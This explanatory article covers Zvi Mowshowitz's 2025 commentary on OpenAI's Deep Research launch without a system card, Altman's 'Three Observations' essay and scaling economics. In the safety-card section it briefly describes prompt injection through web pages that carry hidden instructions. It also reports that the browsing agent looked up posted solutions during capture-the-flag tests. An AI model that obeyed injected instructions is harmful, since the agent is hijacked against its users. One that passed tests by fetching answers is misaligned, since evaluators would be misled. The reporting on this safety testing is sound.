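# Zvi Mowshowitz on Deep Research, Altman's "Three Observations" and GPT-4.5, February to March 2025

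## Mowshowitz's newsletter and OpenAI at the start of 2025

Zvi Mowshowitz is a New York writer whose newsletter, *Don't Worry About the Vase*, deals mainly with artificial intelligence. In February and March 2025 he published three posts about OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. "We're in Deep Research" reviewed the Deep Research agent, which searches the web for minutes at a time and writes a cited report. The first part of "The Mask Comes Off: A Trio of Tales" attacked "Three Observations", an essay on the economics of AI by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. "On GPT-4.5" reviewed what was then the largest model OpenAI had released. All three posts deal with disputes over how much extra ability a developer gets from extra computing power and what it owes the public when it releases a stronger model.

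Mowshowitz usually publishes five posts a week, all free to read. One is a long round-up of the week's AI news, and most of the others cover a single subject, such as a new model or an interview. *AI #101*, the round-up for the last week of January 2025, covered 29 headings, from everyday uses of chatbots to regulation and the risk of human extinction. Two were titled "The Mask Comes Off", his running label for stories about OpenAI's conduct. By April 2026 the round-ups had reached number 165, and Mowshowitz was reviewing each major model in several parts, starting with the developer's own safety report.

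Mowshowitz fills much of each post with other people's statements, mostly from the social network X. He prints each under its author's name and answers it, sometimes in a line and sometimes at length. In *AI #101* he discussed a paper by Matthew Barnett of the research group Epoch AI. Barnett put the chance that AI drives human wages below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years, and two in three within 100. Mowshowitz thought a steep fall in wages "rather obvious" if AI can replace all human labour, but he objected that the paper pictured an otherwise ordinary economy, with humans in their present form, even after technology had reached physical limits. He then presented a critique by the researcher Richard Ngo and a rival view from the economist Tyler Cowen, and argued against Cowen's view.

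Mowshowitz works quickly and is open about the drawbacks. He shortens quotations, usually without marking the changes, advises readers to check the original where it matters, and admits that he cannot verify everything. In *AI #101* he said that he made a few real corrections a month, not counting typos, and that a few times he had reworked or thrown out a whole post. He does go to companies for answers. For the Deep Research post, he asked OpenAI about its safety testing and printed the reply. His posts are therefore a good record of what informed people were saying within days of a release, but a poor guide to how common each opinion was, since the people he quotes are mostly heavy users and many of them work in AI. In *On GPT-4.5*, Mowshowitz made much the same complaint about user impressions in general, saying that they are unsystematic, rely on small samples, and leave plenty of room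 to fool oneself.

In *We're in Deep Research*, Mowshowitz assumes that AI will eventually outperform all of humanity combined at every cognitive task. He worries that people will then lose control of the future, either suddenly or gradually, as they hand more and more decisions and resources to systems that outcompete them. He regards debates about redistributing the wealth from AI as secondary, because there will be plenty to share if humans keep control and tax policy won't matter if they don't. He is also an enthusiastic user who tells his readers to pay for the best models, so his posts can shift between buying advice and alarm about the technology.

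### Two ways to spend computing power

The first stage of building a language model is pretraining. The developer has a neural network predict each next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text, and adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the errors. A standard approximation for the number of arithmetic operations this takes is *C* ≈ 6*ND*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens in the training text. Scaling up usually means raising both. Measured relationships called scaling laws link performance to computing power and data. Prediction error falls smoothly but slowly as *C* grows, and each further cut of the same proportion requires multiplying the computing power rather than adding a fixed amount.

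In reasoning training, which follows pretraining, the developer gives the model problems, many with answers that a program can check, and lets it write out long chains of intermediate steps. Reinforcement learning then makes the chains that end in correct answers more likely. According to OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* (2025), models trained this way learn to refine their reasoning, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes.

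The finished model also takes more computation to run, because it writes far more before it answers. A model with *N* parameters needs roughly 2*NT* operations to produce *T* tokens. A bigger pretraining run usually raises *N*, and so the computation per token, while reasoning training raises *T*. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 10¹⁴ operations for a plain reply of 500 tokens, and 40 times as many if it writes 20,000 tokens on the way to its answer.

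*AI #101* contains a real example, from a leaderboard for Cybench, a set of cybersecurity exercises. o3-mini solved about 26% of the tasks, compared with 20% for both Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's earlier o1-preview. OpenAI had not yet set a price for o3-mini, so the testers used the token price of its predecessor, o1-mini. At that price, the o3-mini run cost $80.21, compared with $28.47 for o1-mini. Since the assumed price per token was the same, o3-mini must have used a lot more tokens, as Mowshowitz concluded.

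A developer can pursue both pretraining and reasoning, since a reasoning model is a pretrained model with a further stage of training. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) presented GPT-4.5 as a step forward in scaling up pretraining. It described the two approaches as complementary, and gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 as examples of scaling pretraining and o1 and o3-mini as examples of scaling reasoning. The models that matter for the three posts divide as follows.

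| Model | Available from | Where the improvement came from |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | A much larger pretraining run than GPT-3.5's |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | A faster, cheaper successor to GPT-4 that also handles images and sound; no reasoning training |
| o1 | Preview in September 2024, full version in December 2024 | Reasoning training |
| o3-mini | 31 January 2025 | Reasoning training in a small, fast model |
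| o3 | Announced December 2024; inside Deep Research from 2 February 2025; on its own in April 2025 | Further reasoning training |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | More pretraining |

GPT-4o is the hardest to place, because OpenAI has not said how much computing power it used to train the model. In the comments under *On GPT-4.5*, a reader outside the company guessed that models of GPT-4o's generation might have used four or five times as much as the original GPT-4, and that GPT-4.5 might have used only three or four times as much as those models.

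Deep Research belongs with the reasoning models, but it can also take actions of its own. In One Useful Thing's *The End of Search, The Beginning of Research*, Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, described it as the point where reasoning models met agents, the term for systems that can act in this way. GPT-4.5 was not a reasoning model, and Axios' *GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025) quoted OpenAI calling it "our last non-chain-of-thought model".

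### Safety tests and promises to publish them

A system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's safety tests and their results. In the card for o3-mini, a typical example, OpenAI reported testing whether the model refused harmful requests, whether known tricks for getting round those refusals ("jailbreaks") still worked, and how often it made things up. On a set of questions about people, o3-mini invented answers 14.8% of the time, about half the rate of o1-mini, though it got only 21.7% of the questions right. OpenAI also hired outside testers to provoke bad behaviour ("red teaming"). They compared models side by side without being told their names, and judged o3-mini safer than GPT-4o in 73% to 83% of the pairings, depending on who did the rating, and about as safe as o1.

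The last part of the card covers the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for rating dangerous capabilities. In early 2025 the framework tracked four kinds of risk:

- cybersecurity;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- persuasion;
- model autonomy, which includes the ability to do the kind of research that could improve the model itself.

Each got a rating of Low, Medium, High or Critical. OpenAI's staff first tested a version of the model that they had trained to help without refusing, so that refusals would not hide what it could do. If the results reached or approached a set threshold, the internal Safety Advisory Group examined them further before settling the rating. The staff then rated the model again with its safeguards in place. OpenAI could deploy a model only if its rating after safeguards was Medium or below, and could continue developing it only if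 that rating was High or below.

o3-mini came out at Medium for everything except cybersecurity, where it was Low. It was the first OpenAI model to reach Medium for autonomy. It stayed short of High because it still did badly on tests modelled on real machine-learning research. OpenAI warned that all these results were a lower bound, since better prompting, longer runs or additional software around the model could bring out abilities that the tests had missed. This version of the framework had only a few months left. As Don't Worry About the Vase reported, OpenAI replaced it with a second version just before releasing o3 that spring.

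The deployment rule determined whether OpenAI could release a model, but the company's promises to publish test results were separate and voluntary. In July 2023, OpenAI and six other developers promised the White House that they would have their models red-teamed before release and publish a report for every significant new public release. Each report would cover the safety evaluations, the model's important limitations, its effects on problems such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing. The promises about particular models applied only to those more powerful overall than anything already on the market, with GPT-4 named as one of the benchmarks.

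The second set dates from May 2024, when sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, to assess their models against those thresholds before deployment, and to hold back any model whose risks could not be kept below the thresholds. They also promised to be open about how they did this, except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit.

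Mowshowitz treats the two sets of commitments together, as a promise to release safety information for "all new significant model public releases". That wording comes from the White House commitments; the Seoul text focuses more on thresholds and procedures. Neither set a deadline in days or specified whether a product open to anyone who pays $200 a month counts as a public release, a question raised by Deep Research. Because the promises apply to the most powerful or "frontier" models, their reach depends largely on who decides which models those are. Mowshowitz objected on this point when OpenAI described GPT-4.5 as less than a frontier model.

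### DeepSeek and the release calendar

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming tests. Anyone could download R1 and read its chain of reasoning, which OpenAI kept hidden for its own models. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for o1. Within a week its app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store, and on 27 January the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value.

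Much of the alarm came from a training cost figure of about $5.6 million. It covered only the final training run of V3, the pretrained model on which R1 was built, and left out earlier research and experiments. Mowshowitz called the figure misleading in *AI #102*. A week earlier, in *AI #101*, he had quoted the researcher Peter Wildeford, who had seen nothing to convince him that DeepSeek had done something American laboratories could not easily match. Mowshowitz himself commented that people were not giving Google's cheap reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a fair trial.

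Mowshowitz suspected that DeepSeek's R1 had made OpenAI hurry. His impression, which he labelled unconfirmed, was that OpenAI rushed out Deep Research to change the conversation, and he later found it plausible that pressure from DeepSeek had helped to bring out GPT-4.5. Some evidence supports him. Altman wrote on X on 27 January that OpenAI would "pull up some releases" in response to the new competitor, without saying which. Shortly before Deep Research launched, he also promised that the company's "next agent" would be available from the start on Plus, the $20-a-month subscription. Deep Research, which he introduced as "our next agent", went only to the $200 Pro tier, so the plan had evidently changed at short notice.

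Other evidence suggests that OpenAI was not just reacting to R1. Altman had said in December that o3-mini would arrive around the end of January, and it did. DeepSeek was also not OpenAI's only rival. Google had launched its own product called Deep Research on 11 December 2024, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2025) in *Introducing Perplexity Deep Research*. R1 probably affected the timing of OpenAI's Deep Research, but nobody outside OpenAI has shown by how much.

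The events that the three posts respond to took less than five weeks:

- **31 January 2025:** OpenAI releases o3-mini, with a system card.
- **2 February:** OpenAI launches Deep Research for Pro subscribers, without one.
- **3 February:** Mowshowitz, in *o3-mini Early Days and the OpenAI AMA*, reviews o3-mini and puts off Deep Research because he needs more time.
- **4 February:** Mowshowitz publishes "We're in Deep Research".
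- **9 February:** Altman publishes "Three Observations".
- **10 February:** Elon Musk offers $97.4 billion for the stake that OpenAI's nonprofit parent holds in the business, the subject of 80,000 Hours' *Emergency pod* (2025) two days later.
- **14 February:** Mowshowitz publishes "The Mask Comes Off: A Trio of Tales", which takes in both Altman's essay and Musk's bid.
- **25 February:** OpenAI publishes a system card for Deep Research and opens the agent to Plus subscribers.
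- **27 February:** OpenAI releases GPT-4.5 to Pro subscribers and to developers. Simon Willison (2025), in *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*, notes that this time the system card came with it.
- **3 March:** Mowshowitz publishes "On GPT-4.5".

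## Deep Research and its missing system card

OpenAI built Deep Research on an early version of o3. According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), the company trained the model further by reinforcement learning on purpose-built browsing tasks. Some tasks had a definite right answer, while others were open-ended and came with a rubric listing what a good report should contain. A reasoning model graded each attempt against the answer or the rubric. Through this training, the agent learned to search, click, scroll, read files, run Python programs and combine material from many websites.

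The finished agent chooses each search after reading the results of the last one. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) prints part of a run on a deliberately awkward question, which asks what nano-compound was studied in a 2012 conference paper in the journal *Scientific Reports* that never mentions plasmons. The agent searched for nanoparticle papers and began to focus on carbon nanoparticles in food caramels. It then found a listing of conference papers, reached a page that seemed to be blocking it, and tried to find a cached copy. At one point it had narrowed the candidates to four papers, some of which it could rule out because they mentioned plasmons. Runs took 5 to 30 minutes.

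In *We're in Deep Research*, Mowshowitz wrote that Google's agent of the same name, unlike OpenAI's, searched for sources first, showed them to the user, and then compiled the report. He called OpenAI's method a huge upgrade. An agent that chooses all its sources at the start can't follow up leads it finds while reading them.

The method uses a lot of inference compute, the computing power a model uses when it answers. In OpenAI's tests on expert-level tasks, the agent passed more of them when it could make more searches and other tool calls. The company's charts only go up to 25%, though, so it still failed most of them. Altman advertised the product as "50 cents of compute for 500 dollars of value", and someone on X replied that DeepSeek would do it for 5 cents. Mowshowitz thought the difference hardly mattered. If a report really is worth $500, he argued, 45 cents is trivial next to the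 effort of working out what you want, writing the prompt and reading the result, and even a tiny gain in quality is worth more. He made an exception for anyone generating reports in bulk.

Deep Research's headline result was 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of more than 3,000 expert-level questions in over 100 subjects. o1 had scored 9.1%, and o3-mini at its high setting had scored 13.0% on the text-only questions. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris pointed out that the exam's makers had deliberately picked questions that the best models of the time got wrong. This made those models' scores artificially low, so a later model could score higher just by making different mistakes. Mowshowitz added that the comparison was unfair because Deep Research had a browser and Python, but he still considered the jump "quite big". On GAIA, a test of practical questions that call for browsing and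 other tools, OpenAI reported a much smaller gain, from a previous best of 63.6% to 67.4% on a single attempt. That is probably the fairer comparison, since the earlier record-holder presumably had tools too.

### What the first users found

When he published his review, Mowshowitz had not yet bought the $200 subscription, which he admitted was a mistake. He based his verdict on other people's trials, reports they shared, and his own experience with Google's version. He put the quality at about the level of a graduate student intern. Abu El Banat, who tested it on questions in his own profession, said nearly the same, saying that the report covered the basics, lacked some specialist knowledge, and contained two or three real insights. Peter Wildeford found that it did one or two hours of initial desk research in about ten minutes, but he did not think it could replace even a research assistant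 at his institute.

Deep Research worked very well for shopping, because a buyer wants to know what is available, where and at what price, can tolerate a few errors, and will check the details before paying. People also liked it for fields they barely knew. It was much worse at picking out what mattered. Mowshowitz complained that both companies' agents bury the reader in text, and that a user who asks for one number, such as the average age at which American football kickers retire, doesn't get it by default. When Colin Fraser asked which player each NBA team would use to guard LeBron James, the answer often named players who had left the team.

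The most worrying report came from a tester called Ted, who tried the agent on a complex subfield he knew well. He judged about 90% of the result to be a coherent high-level summary of earlier work and 10% to be total nonsense that a non-expert couldn't have identified. That is one person's estimate from one field, but it is a reason to be cautious about praise from people who used the agent to explore unfamiliar subjects. As another user, Siebe, pointed out, they don't have the expertise to know whether it summarised those subjects well.

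Some of the nonsense probably came from the sources. Steve Sokolowski gave the agent the complaint from his lawsuit and asked it to argue the other side. It produced weak arguments when it drew on Reddit and on articles that lawyers write to attract clients, and better ones when it worked from the text of actual cases. OpenAI had admitted at launch that the agent could struggle to tell authoritative information from rumour and often failed to convey how uncertain it was. Consistent with this, OpenAI's system card reports that on bias-test questions without enough information to answer, where the right response is "unknown", Deep Research got 63% right, compared with 96% for o1.

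Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, suggested that Deep Research might be the beginning of the end for Wikipedia, and that this would be fine. Mowshowitz disagreed strongly. Wikipedia is reliable for most purposes, people can cite it, every reader gets the same text, and its editors have already removed what isn't worth including. It is also a key part of AI training data. Brown explained that he meant articles generated in advance and stored for everyone to read. That would give every reader the same text, but it wouldn't improve reliability or selection, which were the agent's weak points. Mowshowitz answered that Deep Research is for questions Wikipedia doesn't cover, because they are too specific or can't meet its standards for sources. He thought an AI that could do Wikipedia's job better would have to be good enough at everything else to raise far bigger problems.

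### The limited-release argument

Two days after publishing a system card for o3-mini, OpenAI launched Deep Research, which was based on the full o3, a stronger model, without a system card or any account of red teaming. Mowshowitz called this "strongly against the spirit" of the voluntary commitments to publish safety information. He also thought OpenAI should have used Deep Research when testing o3-mini and should use it in all future tests for dangerous capabilities, presumably because an attacker could combine it with the model being tested.

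The launch announcement mentioned safety only vaguely. OpenAI promised "even more rigorous testing" over the coming weeks and months, and access for Plus subscribers in about a month if the tests went well. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at the company, asked whether this meant OpenAI had run automated tests but no red teaming yet, and whether it would withdraw the product if later tests produced a High rating. He agreed that releasing a system gradually and learning from its use had value, but not that "anything goes as long as it's 200/month".

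On 3 February OpenAI added a statement to the announcement and sent the same text to Mowshowitz. It said it had tested the early version of o3 under its Preparedness Framework before launch and rated it Medium risk, had run further tests on the risks of browsing, and would publish a system card when it extended access to Plus users. Mowshowitz also got confirmation that OpenAI tests a model before even a limited release, but considers itself obliged to publish a system card only when the model reaches Plus subscribers, free users, or developers using the API.

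Mowshowitz replied that anyone could pay the $200, perhaps through a VPN if they lived in a country where it wasn't available, and could open several accounts to get past the limit of 100 queries a month. He saw a real difference between a chat window and an API, but hardly any between a $20 subscription and a $200 one. He had some sympathy for OpenAI because the agent was slow, the queries were limited, and he thought it was probably safe. But he worried about the precedent, and about what the company would do when the pressure and the stakes were higher if it cut this corner under the pressure of early 2025.

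OpenAI's best argument is the limit on queries, but it applies only to some risks. The company later used it in the system card, saying that an expensive, slow model with limited queries was a poor tool for mass persuasion. Someone looking for help with a weapon, however, might need only a few good answers, and a hundred queries a month is plenty for that.

### What the card contained

OpenAI published the card on 25 February, 23 days after the launch and on the day it opened the agent to Plus subscribers, as promised. The card rated Deep Research Medium in all four risk categories, making it the first OpenAI model to reach Medium for cybersecurity.

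The rating came from "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Most of these exercises come from public competitions, and people post their solutions online, so an agent that can browse may look up the answer. OpenAI found many runs in which this had happened and recalculated the results without them.

| Level of exercise | Solved within 12 attempts, no browsing | Solved within 12 attempts, with browsing | Success rate per attempt, with browsing | The same, without runs that found answers or hints online |
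|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 82% | 92% | 62.9% | 59.1% |
| College | 55% | 91% | 56.8% | 39% |
| Professional | 47% | 70% | 29.6% | 17.7% |

Once OpenAI removed the contaminated runs, the success rates with and without browsing differed by less than the margin of error, so browsing had apparently added little real hacking ability. The Medium rating still stands because the model met the threshold without browsing. OpenAI also cautioned that the exercises are much easier than a real attack, since the solver knows that a weakness exists and gets a hint about where to start.

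OpenAI wrote that several of its biology tests showed its models to be "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. That ability would warrant a High rating, and OpenAI expected its models to reach it soon. It rated Deep Research Medium because the model could help experts plan the reproduction of a known threat. Deep Research scored about 70% on multiple-choice questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, above the 63% that marked the 80th percentile of PhD-level experts. But it scored only 28% when it had to find and fix errors in laboratory protocols without a list of options, compared with 42% for the median expert. Outside specialists who tried the model concluded that it would not fully enable an average novice.

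Some of this would have been useful on 2 February. The statement of 3 February gave the overall rating, Medium, but o3-mini had the same overall rating, so readers could not tell that the cybersecurity rating had gone up. The biology warning was a more serious omission. OpenAI used it to urge other people to act, for instance by improving the physical security of dangerous materials, and there was no good reason for them to hear it three weeks late. Early subscribers would also have wanted to know about prompt injection, in which a web page carries hidden instructions that hijack the agent. OpenAI's safety training had cut the success rate of its text-based test attacks from between 1.5% and 4% to around zero, but it expected some real attacks to be more advanced than its tests.

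OpenAI's deployment rule allowed release at a Medium rating, so publishing the card earlier would not have shown that the company had broken it. It may not have been possible to finish the whole card by launch. OpenAI said it did further human and automated testing between the launch and the wider release, but did not date the individual tests. It could still have published the ratings and the biology warning on the first day and added the rest later. Mowshowitz was right about the principle, although there is no sign that the delay caused any harm.

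The forecast about biology came true within five months. In April 2025 OpenAI introduced a cheaper version of Deep Research, based on the small reasoning model o4-mini, and gave free users a few queries a month. In July it combined Deep Research with Operator, its agent for doing tasks on websites, in a product called ChatGPT agent. As a precaution, OpenAI treated that product as High for biological and chemical risk, which it had not done for any earlier release. It published the system card on the day of the launch.

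### California's reporting rule

SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026, requires a developer to publish a report on a new or substantially modified frontier model before or when it deploys the model. The text, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines deploying as making the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The only exception is access given mainly so that the third party can develop or evaluate the model.

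A paid limited release would count under a plain reading of the definition, which doesn't mention price or the number of users. People who pay $200 a month are buying a product to use. Evaluation was hardly the primary purpose of the sale, though OpenAI could point out that it was also learning from their use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card that covers these points is enough, and so is a much shorter document, though it would have to contain more than the single word "Medium".

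It is harder to say whether SB 53 would have covered Deep Research, because the law applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Pretraining a model with a trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, by the usual approximation of six per parameter per token. That is just below the threshold, and a substantial amount of reinforcement learning could bring the total above it. OpenAI has not said how much compute it used to train the early o3. If the total was below the threshold, the company could launch the same product today without a report, regardless of the model's results on the biology tests.

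Limited releases are still common, but developers now tend to restrict their strongest models by who the customer is. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reported that Google began offering Gemini 4 Carbon to selected cybersecurity defenders in October 2026, and that Anthropic keeps Mythos 5.2 for vetted users in cybersecurity and the life sciences. Anthropic published a system card covering both Mythos and its generally available counterpart, Fable. Vetting addresses Mowshowitz's complaint that anyone could buy access, but it does not excuse a developer from disclosure under SB 53, because vetted customers also use the model.

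### One per cent of the world's tasks

After the launch, Altman wrote that his "very approximate vibe" was that Deep Research could do "a single-digit percentage of all economically valuable tasks in the world". Mowshowitz thought it could do at least 1% with proper usage, but he would have said the same of o1-pro or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given a little extra software to help them work in steps. That makes the figure weak evidence that Deep Research was a milestone. Respondents to a poll put the figure lower, between 0.1% and 1%.

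Nobody has measured the share that Altman was talking about. The closest measure is an index of freelance work that the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI introduced in October 2025. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes it as 240 real projects from 23 freelance fields, including architecture, game development and video animation. The projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth over $140,000, or about 25 hours and nearly $600 each. An AI agent has to do each project from start to finish, and its score is the percentage of projects it completes to the standard expected of a paid professional.

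The best agent scored 2.5% when the index appeared. By July 2026 the leader, Anthropic's Fable 5, had reached 15.8%, partly because of better software around the models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

The index's 2.5% and 15.8% measure something different from Altman's single-digit percentage, so they neither confirm his estimate nor show growth from it. Altman was counting tasks, many of which take minutes, and a person could choose them, write the prompt and repair the output. The index counts whole projects and gives no credit for a useful first draft. Deep Research produced written reports, so it would have failed an animation project however well it had researched the subject. Altman's total, however, covered all the world's work, including nursing, farming and construction. The index covers only work that a freelancer can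 deliver as files, so an agent could complete every project in it and still be unable to do most of the world's jobs.

Even within office work, the result depends on whose standard the agent has to meet. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two models and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of the six met Epoch's standard for its own employees.

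## Altman's "Three Observations" and Mowshowitz's reply

A week after Deep Research launched, Altman published *Three Observations* on his personal blog. The essay is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he loosely defined as a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields. He made three claims about its economics:

- A model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, chiefly training compute, data and inference compute.
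- The cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, and lower prices lead to much more use.
- The socioeconomic value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential in nature".

Altman wrote that, given his claim about value, he saw no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future. He then imagined a million AI software engineers, each able to do a junior colleague's tasks that take up to a couple of days. He wrote that by 2035, anyone should be able to command as much intellectual capacity as everyone combined had in 2025.

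Mowshowitz replied five days later, in the first part of "A Trio of Tales". He had some doubts about the economics, but he was angry about the future Altman described and the dangers Altman left out.

### What ever-larger investment depends on

The logarithm claim can be written as *I* = log₁₀ *R*, where *I* is intelligence and *R* is resources. Multiplying *R* by ten adds 1 to *I*, whether spending goes from $1 million to $10 million or from $10 billion to $100 billion. Taken alone, this is discouraging for an investor, because each gain of 1 in *I* costs ten times as much as the one before.

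Suppose value grows exponentially with intelligence, so that *V* = 10^(*kI*) for some constant *k*. Substituting log₁₀ *R* for *I* gives *V* = *R*^*k*, where *R* is the resources spent. Value per dollar is then *R*^(*k*−1), which falls as spending grows if *k* is below 1 and rises only if *k* is above 1. For example, if each one-point increase in intelligence doubles the value, *k* is about 0.3, and spending ten times as much yields only twice the value.

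With super-exponential growth, the multiplier increases at each step. If it grows without limit, it eventually exceeds ten, and from then on every step raises the value per dollar. The table compares a constant multiplier of 2 with one that starts at 2 and doubles at each step, using numbers invented for illustration.

| Resources | Value, constant multiplier | Value per dollar | Value, growing multiplier | Value per dollar |
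|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 4 | 0.04 | 8 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 8 | 0.008 | 64 | 0.064 |
| 10,000 | 16 | 0.0016 | 1,024 | 0.10 |
| 100,000 | 32 | 0.0003 | 32,768 | 0.33 |
| 1,000,000 | 64 | 0.00006 | 2,097,152 | 2.1 |

So Altman's case for ever-larger investment depends on his claim about value. Even if he is right about the shape of the curve, higher returns may be a long way off. In this example, value per dollar falls for three steps and doesn't pass its starting level until spending has grown a millionfold.

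The value also has to reach the people who pay for the computers. Altman wrote about value to society, most of which could go to customers, especially if the price of a given ability falls 90% within a year. In September 2025, Altman (2025) called more compute "the literal key to increasing revenue" in *Abundant Intelligence*. The following April, in *Our principles*, Altman (2026) listed buying huge amounts of compute on relatively small revenue among the things OpenAI does that "look weird".

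Altman gave no data for the claim about value. For the logarithm claim he cited scaling laws, but those predict how well a model predicts text, and connecting that to intelligence requires a further argument. Benchmarks provide some evidence. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work showing that scores rise with the logarithm of inference compute until they approach the maximum. GPT-4.5 soon became a much-discussed test of the claim for pretraining.

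Mowshowitz didn't reject the logarithm claim, but he wrote that even if we fully accept it, we learn less from it than we might think. The algebra supports him, since the formula gives the resources needed for each step up in intelligence but not how useful that step is. He was undecided about the value of added intelligence because he found "linear intelligence" hard to define. He pointed out that many jobs require only enough intelligence, and a genius does them hardly any better, while other work rewards skill and intelligence super-exponentially above a necessary threshold.

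The problem of definition is serious because, if intelligence means the logarithm of resources, a "linear" increase is just another tenfold increase in spending. On a different scale, such as exam marks, the same gains in value could look exponential or even linear. The relation between value and resources is the part worth testing, because it doesn't depend on how intelligence is measured. Its shape for the whole economy would depend on the mix of Mowshowitz's two kinds of work, which neither he nor Altman tried to estimate.

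### How fast prices have fallen

Altman's example was much steeper than a tenfold fall every year. He wrote that the price per token had dropped about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024, which would be about 55-fold a year. A tenfold yearly fall comes to about 18-fold over those 15 months.

The list prices don't support this. OpenAI's *GPT-4* page lists $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. In June 2025 Willison (2025) listed GPT-4o at $2.50 and $10, so the price had fallen 12-fold for input and 6-fold for output. The example as written is therefore wrong by a factor of more than ten. Altman may have been thinking of GPT-4o mini, a smaller model whose input price of $0.15 is 1/200 of GPT-4's.

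The general rule holds up better. Gundlach and colleagues at MIT collected prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model had used on a benchmark, to account for the extra tokens that reasoning models use. They estimated that, among the models that offered the best value at the time, the cost of a given score fell about 5-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and about 12-fold a year on competition mathematics. They also estimated a fall of about 5-fold a year for software engineering, but had too few models to rule out no fall at all.

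They summarise this as 5-fold to 10-fold a year, which puts Altman's figure at the top of the range. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* uses the same range but gives reasons why the trend might slow. Much of the saving comes from training small models to imitate large ones, and below some size a model may not work well as an agent however it is trained. These small models also tend to do better on benchmarks than in other uses, so the measured fall may be larger than the real one.

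Altman's comparison with Moore's law, which he put at a doubling every 18 months, still holds, since even a 5-fold annual fall is about 11-fold over 18 months. But only part of the fall comes from better methods. Gundlach and colleagues used only models that anyone can download and run, to reduce the effect of changing profit margins, and adjusted for cheaper hardware. That left a fall of about 3-fold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still used that estimate in October 2026.

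Mowshowitz expected prices to fall even faster than Altman said if capabilities kept improving, and to keep falling for a while if they mostly stalled. Capabilities did keep improving, but the overall measurements don't show prices falling faster than tenfold a year. The evidence supports him better at the high end, where the cost of the highest GPQA Diamond scores fell about 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest. The drop was even larger on ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract reasoning. According to Aigazine, an early version of o3 had scored 75.7% at $200 per task, and GPT-5.1 scored 72.8% at $0.67 about a year later. Altman responded that he had "consistently underestimated" how quickly the price of intelligence drops. However, this is only one test, and the starting price was extraordinarily high.

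Meanwhile, the best results have become more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model on their benchmarks rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. Both trends can hold at once. If computation becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score requires a hundred times as much of it, the bill rises tenfold. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found a similar split in token prices, which halved every 1.1 years for the cheapest class of models but showed no clear trend for flagship models, because reasoning models were priced so much higher. Customers get the saving Altman described if they are happy with last year's ability, but may pay more each year if they always want the best model.

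### The missing danger

Altman wrote that AGI was in one sense just another tool, but in another the beginning of something about which it is hard not to say "this time it's different". His examples were astonishing economic growth, cures for all diseases and more time with family. Mowshowitz called the essay "a cartoon villain speech". He thought the important difference was that AI is turning from a tool into agents that compete with people. He compared Altman's remark that the effects on society would be "significant" to saying that a nuclear bomb would have a significant effect on an area's nightlife.

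He also thought that Altman's picture of 2035 made no sense on its own terms. If everyone has "unlimited genius" to direct, he asked, how would people stay in control of it? Anyone with an important decision would be afraid not to hand it over to the AI, and people would set their AIs against each other. A reader who defended the essay in an online discussion called the goal reasonable if you assume that alignment succeeds, meaning that the systems' goals reliably match people's. Mowshowitz's questions apply even then, because people whose AIs obey them perfectly can still compete and fight.

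Mowshowitz is right about the omission. Altman acknowledged some problems, including that the balance of power between capital and labour "could easily get messed up". On safety, he wrote that OpenAI never wants to be reckless and that safety and individual empowerment would require trade-offs. But the only loss of control he described was people losing their autonomy to authoritarian governments that use AI for mass surveillance. His essay went beyond economics to cures for all diseases and the state of the world in 2035, so it could have included a sentence on whether people would still be in charge.

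Mowshowitz was less fair about another line, "Technically speaking, the road in front of us looks fairly clear". He took it to mean that the technical safety problems were solved, and called it a lie. Altman immediately added that public policy and collective opinion matter a lot, so he may only have meant that OpenAI knew how to build more capable systems. Either way, Altman gave readers no hint that the safety problems were still open.

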